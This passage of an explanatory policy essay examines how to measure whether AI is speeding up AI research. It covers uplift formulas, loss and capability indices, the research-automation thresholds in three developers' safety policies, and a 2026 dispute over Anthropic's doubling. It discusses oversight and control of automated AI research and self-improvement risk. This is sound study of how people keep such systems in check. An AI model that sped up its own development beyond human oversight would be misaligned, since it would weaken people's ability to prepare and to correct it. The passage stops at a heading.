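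The first concerns software, which is only one of the two factors in effective compute. Let *s* be the share of total progress that comes from software. If AI makes software improve *x* times as fast and computing power grows as before, the acceleration factor is:

*A* = *s* × *x* + (1 − *s*)

Setting *A* to 2 gives *x* = (1 + *s*)/*s*. If software supplies half of progress, software gains must come 3 times as fast to double the total rate of progress. If it supplies two thirds, they must come 2.5 times as fast.

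The second step is from labour to software. Experiments also need chips, so a common model is a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to describe output that depends on two inputs:

*x* = *u*^*a* × *c*^(1 − *a*)

Here *u* is the labour uplift, *c* is the factor by which computing power for experiments exceeds its previous trend, and *a* is the weight on labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, *a* is 1/2. If there is also no extra computing power, *c* is 1 and the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up. Doubling total progress then requires an uplift of 6.25 if *s* is 2/3, or 9 if *s* is 1/2. Larkfield's acceleration factor of 2.4 would require an uplift of about 9.6 even with the larger software share.

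The same formulas run the other way. An uplift of 4 doubles the speed of software progress, which makes total progress 1.67 times as fast when software supplies two thirds of it. Redwood Research puts slightly more weight on labour (*a* = 0.55) and gets about 1.75. Its post treats weights of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too, and the choice matters a lot, as the uplift needed to double total progress shows:

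| Weight on labour | If software supplies 1/2 of progress | If software supplies 2/3 of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |

Cotra argues that diminishing returns raise the requirement further. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Before AI helped much, developers hired more people and bought more chips every year, which roughly offset the growing difficulty. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide an ever larger uplift to maintain the new pace.

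To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose that software efficiency used to double once a year and that each doubling makes further progress 40% harder. A developer whose software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast will complete 1.25 doublings in six months instead of 0.5. It will then be three quarters of a doubling ahead of its old path, so it will need about 29% more research effort to keep up the new speed. Under the square rule, that takes about 66% more labour, so the required uplift rises from 6.25 to a little over 10.

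Cotra's own estimate is also about 10. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. She then takes a software speed-up of 2 to 3, squares it to get 4 to 9, and adds an allowance for diminishing returns. She calls the result very uncertain but says it fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold gains that staff report.

I wouldn't be the only reader to find that agreement weak, given what METR's trial showed about self-reports.

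She also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so her calculation shows how large the uplift would have to be if METR is right, but it is not independent evidence that METR is right.

The software share is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its software efficiency grows threefold, software supplies 44% of progress and the square rule gives a required uplift of about 11. If software efficiency grows tenfold instead, the share is 62% and the required uplift is about 7.

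The Cobb–Douglas form is itself a guess. It implies that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. In some alternative models, labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, and past a certain point no amount of faster thinking would double progress. Redwood Research leans towards Cobb–Douglas for increases of less than thirtyfold.

Published estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research estimates about 5, and calculates that the AI Futures Project's model implies around 8. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if Anthropic meant the survey's figure of 4. A legal threshold based on labour uplift would depend on which estimate is right, so measuring progress more directly seems better.

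### Research output

One way is to give AI a research task and see how well it does. Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

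That test has a fixed goal, and a program can measure success. Inventing a new training method would be harder. But a model that failed at this could still speed up researchers, who could supply the idea and leave the coding and experiments to the model.

Conversely, a model can pass a test without producing usable work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a standard coding test. Suitable tests are also running out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

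Developers could instead measure the research they finish. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. If AI is producing better algorithms, these reductions should be large and sustained. However, this measure cannot separate AI's contribution from that of people or better data, and a precise figure might require training models that the company has no other use for.

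### Pretraining loss

Developers rarely publish their pretraining loss, but OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the industry should use pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the data shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

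The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, the probability is 47%.

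*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the record of 13 models' loss on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

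But OpenAI's AI research did not necessarily become seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An acceleration factor depends on the earlier period used for comparison, so a developer recovering from a slump will appear to accelerate. A rule could reduce this problem by using the fastest sustained earlier rate as the baseline.

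Mowshowitz also mentions a technical concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible because the test sample is small.

The larger problem is that loss leaves out everything after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise on graded tasks. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight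 frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A reporting threshold would create a weaker version of the same incentive, since a developer could avoid a report by shifting effort to later training.

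A company could also manipulate its model's measured loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that can never output the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler changes to the tokenizer, the data or the training objective would be harder to judge. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think companies would need either good faith or technically competent auditors.

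### Capability indices

A capability index captures gains from every stage of training, so it is the most direct measure of how fast models are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four metrics and finds an acceleration in three, including the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration appears to come from reasoning models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist examines the index separately for each developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first jump, and few people suggested that they did. Nostalgebraist suggests that the second jump may also have come from reasoning models, with Anthropic making the change later. Each company sped up once, and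 the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before.

The index alone cannot show whether a sudden gain came from automated research or from something else, such as a new training method. The difference may not matter to a government that wants time to prepare, since either kind of gain leaves equally little time. But it matters a great deal to anyone trying to learn whether AI has started to speed up its own development.

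Indices also lag behind the research. If automation in January doubles the rate at which Larkfield finds improvements, its score will not change until a model that uses those improvements has been trained and tested. They can disagree with other measures too. OpenAI's loss record shows a sharp break in 2026, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index from METR do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A rule based on loss would have required OpenAI to report in 2026, but a rule based on an index might not have.

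### Metrics to read together

Chan and colleagues, writing in March 2026, expected that no single number would do. They propose 14 metrics, each meant to make up for weaknesses in others. Four deal mainly with how well people can oversee automated research. The other ten bear more directly on its extent or speed:

| Metric | What it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer |
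| Comparative trials | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Expensive, and results vary with the people's skill |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Does not identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and time saved | Subjective |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Reveals company strategy |
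| Time allocation | Hours that researchers spend on each activity, from tracking software | Privacy, and thinking leaves no trace on a screen |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Compute distribution | Computing power used for each research activity | Developers must first classify their usage |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Also moves with chip prices and salaries |
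| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Permission is not the same as use |

Headcount should be combined with other measures because a developer could automate most of its research while hiring more staff. Chan and colleagues think that people could become more valuable as long as some steps still need them. Time records would help to reveal the automation, because researchers would be spending fewer hours on experiments and more on directing and checking AI.

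The compute figures are especially useful because they supply some of the inputs to the formulas above. If Larkfield reported how much computing power it used for training, for experiments and for running its own AI agents, a regulator could estimate how much of the gain came from extra chips. If the index jumped but agents' share of that computing power did not rise, that would suggest another cause, such as a new training method, although more efficient agents could also keep the share flat.

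## How developers' safety policies define a sharp gain

Developers have tried to define a sharp gain in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include a threshold for AI research automation. The policies that Meta and xAI published in 2025 had no such threshold. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control over AI.

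### The current wording

The three companies use two kinds of test. AI meets a job test if it can do the work of certain employees. A company meets a rate test if its progress has sped up by a certain amount.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a job test and a rate test, and meeting either crosses the threshold. The job test is met if Anthropic's models could replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than about five times the cost. The rate test is "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the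 trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, sets a separate level for each of the two tests. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if, for about the same money, it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable.

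OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also has two levels. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if for "several months" it produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework's example is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, which would have to take about four weeks.

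OpenAI has been revising this framework since August 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the old levels to a new model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for training runs, but it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document about compliance with new laws, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control but not self-improvement. The 2025 wording is therefore still OpenAI's only published definition of a sharp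 gain.

### Five elements of a definition

A rate test needs a baseline period, a size, a duration, a rule about cause and something to measure. The three companies fill these in very differently:

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind (acceleration level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline period | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate, both without significant help from AI | 2024 | "Historical rates", with no years given |
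| Size of the speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" |
| How long it must last | Not stated, and an expected doubling also counts | "Several months" | Not stated |
| Must AI be the cause? | It must plausibly be a substantial cause | Yes | Yes |
| What is measured | Aggregate AI capabilities | Time to produce a generational improvement | "AI progress" |

In Anthropic's example of what it means by "double", a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of software progress.

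On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be far harder to reach. Effective compute would have to grow about 59,000-fold (9⁵) in a year. If computing power still tripled, software would have to improve nine times as fast as usual.

### One company under three policies

Larkfield's case shows how much these differences matter. Its index has risen at 24 points a year since January, up from 10. Suppose this pace continues through the end of June, AI is the main cause, and the earlier progress owed little to AI. Larkfield's researchers still choose the problems and judge the results, so AI could not replace them and the company does not meet the strictest job tests.

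Suppose also that a new generation of models is worth about 5 points. A generation used to take Larkfield six months and now takes two and a half, so progress is 2.4 times as fast. Larkfield has crossed Anthropic's threshold, which is 2 times. It has not crossed OpenAI's, because a generation would have to take a fifth of six months, or about five weeks. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it depends on whether Larkfield's managers consider 2.4 times "substantial".

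The first two results could reverse if Larkfield had the same current rate but a different past. Suppose it had gained 15 points a year over three generations before 2024, then only 4 points in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a generation would have taken 15 months. Larkfield now needs a sixth of that time, so it meets OpenAI's rate test. But its current rate of 24 points a year is only 1.6 times its best earlier rate of 15, so it does not meet Anthropic's. The policy that requires the larger multiple is therefore not necessarily the harder one to trigger.

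### From jobs to rates of progress

Anthropic used to define its thresholds more by the jobs a model could do. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute.

The lower level became hard to apply once models could do much of a junior researcher's work. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. A junior researcher writes code, runs experiments, notices odd results and learns on the job. A model can be much better than a person at the first two and worse at the others, and it isn't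 obvious how to weigh these against each other. The job also changes as researchers hand parts of it to models.

OpenAI's description of its "automated research intern" has a similar problem. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the intern can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is useful, but the description leaves out much of what a company hopes an intern will learn to do.

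Two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level test, probably in large part because it was hard to apply. A rate test also comes closer to the underlying worry, since a government that needs time to prepare cares more about how fast capabilities are growing than about whose job a model could do. Anthropic kept a job test but raised it from its most junior researchers to its entire research staff.

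OpenAI's framework treats the job test as a leading indicator and the rate test as a lagging one, which is a good reason to keep both. A company can test whether a new model does a researcher's work in the week the model is ready, but it can see faster progress only after people have used the model for a while.

Anthropic has since had to revise the rate test too. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, an interpretation Anthropic ruled out in April. The distinction mattered because the median researcher in the company's March survey estimated a fourfold gain in output, which would have put Anthropic well past the threshold under that interpretation. Anthropic's website presented the April revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the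 policy, though the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes".

In July Anthropic addressed another case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose ideas become harder to find and Larkfield's progress would fall from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, yet the acceleration factor is 1. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because progress would continue at the same rate if the two effects kept offsetting each other. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway progress, but it also means that a developer could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. In the changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

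### Room for dispute

Every element leaves room for people to disagree in good faith, or for a company to choose the answer it prefers. Even OpenAI's fixed baseline, which looks the easiest to check, is harder to exceed on some measures than on others. The baseline year, 2024, was a fast one for OpenAI on a capability index but a very slow one on pretraining loss.

Anthropic's baseline depends on when AI began to contribute significantly to its research. If that was early 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, the baseline excludes its fast progress in late 2025. If it was 2026, the baseline includes that progress, and a further doubling is much harder to reach. The policy doesn't give a date or define a model generation. Nobody can observe the other half of the baseline, the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI. The dispute over whether Anthropic has already crossed its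 threshold, as Cotra and others think, depends heavily on these details.

The size of a sharp gain is clearest when a company gives a number, but it can still vary with the scale used to measure it. OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up on pretraining loss exceeds the fivefold speed-up in its framework, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no similar speed-up. Whether OpenAI has met the size requirement therefore depends on how it measures a generational improvement, which the framework illustrates with two model names but doesn't define.

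OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, but the 2025 framework does not tie the threshold to any of them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for thresholds that all developers would share, based partly on loss, does not specify their values. Google DeepMind's term "AI progress" is even vaguer because it could mean progress in Google's models or in the whole field.

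Requiring a speedup to last filters out flukes but delays the finding. "Several months" could reasonably mean three or six, and a company moving five times as fast would make 15 months of progress at the old rate in three months and 30 months of progress in six. Anthropic avoids the delay by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This could give the earliest warning of the three, but only if the forecasters are willing to report an awkward forecast.

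Cause may be the hardest element to establish. If a company buys more chips, hires more people and adopts better AI agents in the same year, nobody can observe how much progress it would have made without the agents. Anthropic's standard is fairly easy to meet, because automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause. The other two policies use plain causal language, so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could argue that its new chips caused most of the gain.

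The job tests have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and these are very different levels of automation.

### What a company must do, and whom it must tell

Anthropic's policy lists two sets of precautions next to the threshold. The first is the company's own plans, such as ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work and systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended. The second is what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do, including protecting model weights from the world's strongest attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet the second set unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

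This arrangement is looser than Anthropic's 2025 policy, which allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Crossing the current threshold has two firmer consequences. If Anthropic cuts important information from the public version of a risk report that covers a model past this threshold, an outside reviewer must examine the report. And if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

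Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks significantly exceeding those it has already analysed in public, whether from automated research or from misbehaviour in high-stakes settings. Of the three policies' requirements, this is the closest to an event notice. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination about risk, so a doubling of its rate of progress would not by itself trigger the requirement. The policy also does not require Anthropic to notify a government.

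If a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate government authorities where this would help safety. A model that had sped up Google's research fivefold would not qualify if the company thought it had the risk under control. Crossing either research threshold does oblige Google to write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, which includes automating AI research. Google can continue to develop the model in the meantime.

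On paper, OpenAI attaches stronger restrictions to its levels. It will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. The critique also says that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

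The framework commits OpenAI to publishing its test results for major releases, but sets no deadline for disclosing an internal model. OpenAI has voluntarily gone further. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Companies can evidently give early public notice when they want to. Hacking ability may be an easier case, though, because a company can test a model for it directly, without waiting months to see whether progress speeds up.

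### Companies judge and rewrite their own thresholds

In all three policies, the company decides whether it has crossed the threshold. After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders asked whether the models responsible had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if they had not, OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how the threshold works. The framework gave no one outside the company a way to overrule its decision. A commentary on Google's latest update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement.

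The companies can also change the definitions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, and its corporate bodies review each update. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

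Many revisions have sensible motives. For example, an entry-level researcher was a poor benchmark by 2026. But Anthropic's April and July revisions both excluded situations that some readers might have counted as crossing the threshold, at a time when the company was getting closer to it. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records what changed, so outsiders can see when the threshold has changed, though they cannot prevent it. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the thresholds are good ones.

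## The 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its policy, a doubling of its rate of progress due largely to AI. It based this claim on what it expected from future models. A document dated one day earlier said that its newest model had not met the threshold. METR had spent much of the autumn studying the same question with far more internal data than outsiders usually get, and its researchers were unsure of the answer too.

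### A survey of sixteen people

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Under the job test Anthropic used at the time, Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so Anthropic concluded that the model could not automate AI research. It also ruled out automation of other sciences, because it treated AI research as an early proxy for them.

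Anthropic could no longer settle the first step with its automated tests, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been unanimous in Anthropic's favour. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

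Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, had become more pessimistic about the model. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it read only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can still bias a result, since nobody asks the others whether they were too relaxed.

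The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and a label above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also found a gap in the risk report's argument itself, which did not cover the possibility that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. For example, AI could do the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. The rate test that Anthropic adopted later in February covers this possibility.

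In the end METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report. Much of the evidence that persuaded it didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision.

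METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said that the report ran to 186 pages, covered February to July, and still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) said that the report also mentioned an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

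By then the rate test was in force. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since.

METR read a private version that was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

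At 1.97 times the old rate, a company makes about 11 days less than two years' worth of progress in a year. No measure of AI progress is nearly precise enough to detect that difference. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason to err on the low side. But readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

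The doubts in the private report don't look like trade secrets, either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but in November it apparently left in both the 1.97 figure and the admission. If disclosing them was harmless then, publishing them in August probably would have been harmless too.

METR concluded only that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

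### A warning to investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus's passage on acceleration. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, from 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened at least once, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

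The second version still said that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and was assessing the data. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The article also reports that Anthropic was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

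A company about to sell shares can get into trouble for hiding a risk from investors, but telling them that its AI is speeding up its research can also help sell the shares. The article on DoNews says the disclosure supports Anthropic's claim to a technical lead but also hints at safety limits that could slow the business down. Anthropic may therefore have less incentive to play down the speed-up in a prospectus than in a safety document, and may even have an incentive to play it up.

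### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to do the assessment, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

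METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, along with staff surveys and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. For the unreleased models, it relied on scores that Anthropic provided.

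METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and it may not carry over to messier work. The main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates look quite different depending on which one a reader picks:

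| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| Overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | Near 1.3 or near 3 | 16 or 36 |

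The confidence interval covers only statistical noise within one method of analysis. The third row shows the range of results under other reasonable analytical choices, and the lower end of that range shows almost no acceleration.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, did not explain the acceleration. But that doesn't establish that AI was the cause, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence that it was.

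### What moves the estimate

The estimated speed-up was higher when unreleased models were counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the figure rose during the autumn. In late September Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and its documentation for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised this to 1.9. He says one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had not otherwise changed, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. The people best placed to see the acceleration were therefore those with access to models that outsiders could not test.

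When METR included all developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4, which weakens the case for a doubling. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison makes the rivals look better than they are and 1.4 is too low. The first explanation would mean that much of the doubling was an artefact. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require tests that no developer had trained for.

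The choice of October 2025 as the dividing line also matters. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up on reasoning models. A one-off improvement like this raises the measured rate only temporarily. METR's claim that AI drives most of the *current* speed-up therefore depends on what happened in the months after that first jump, and a few months of index scores provide little evidence about that.

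Even so, the estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's number didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but he was very surprised that it surprised so many others, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months.

### The redactions

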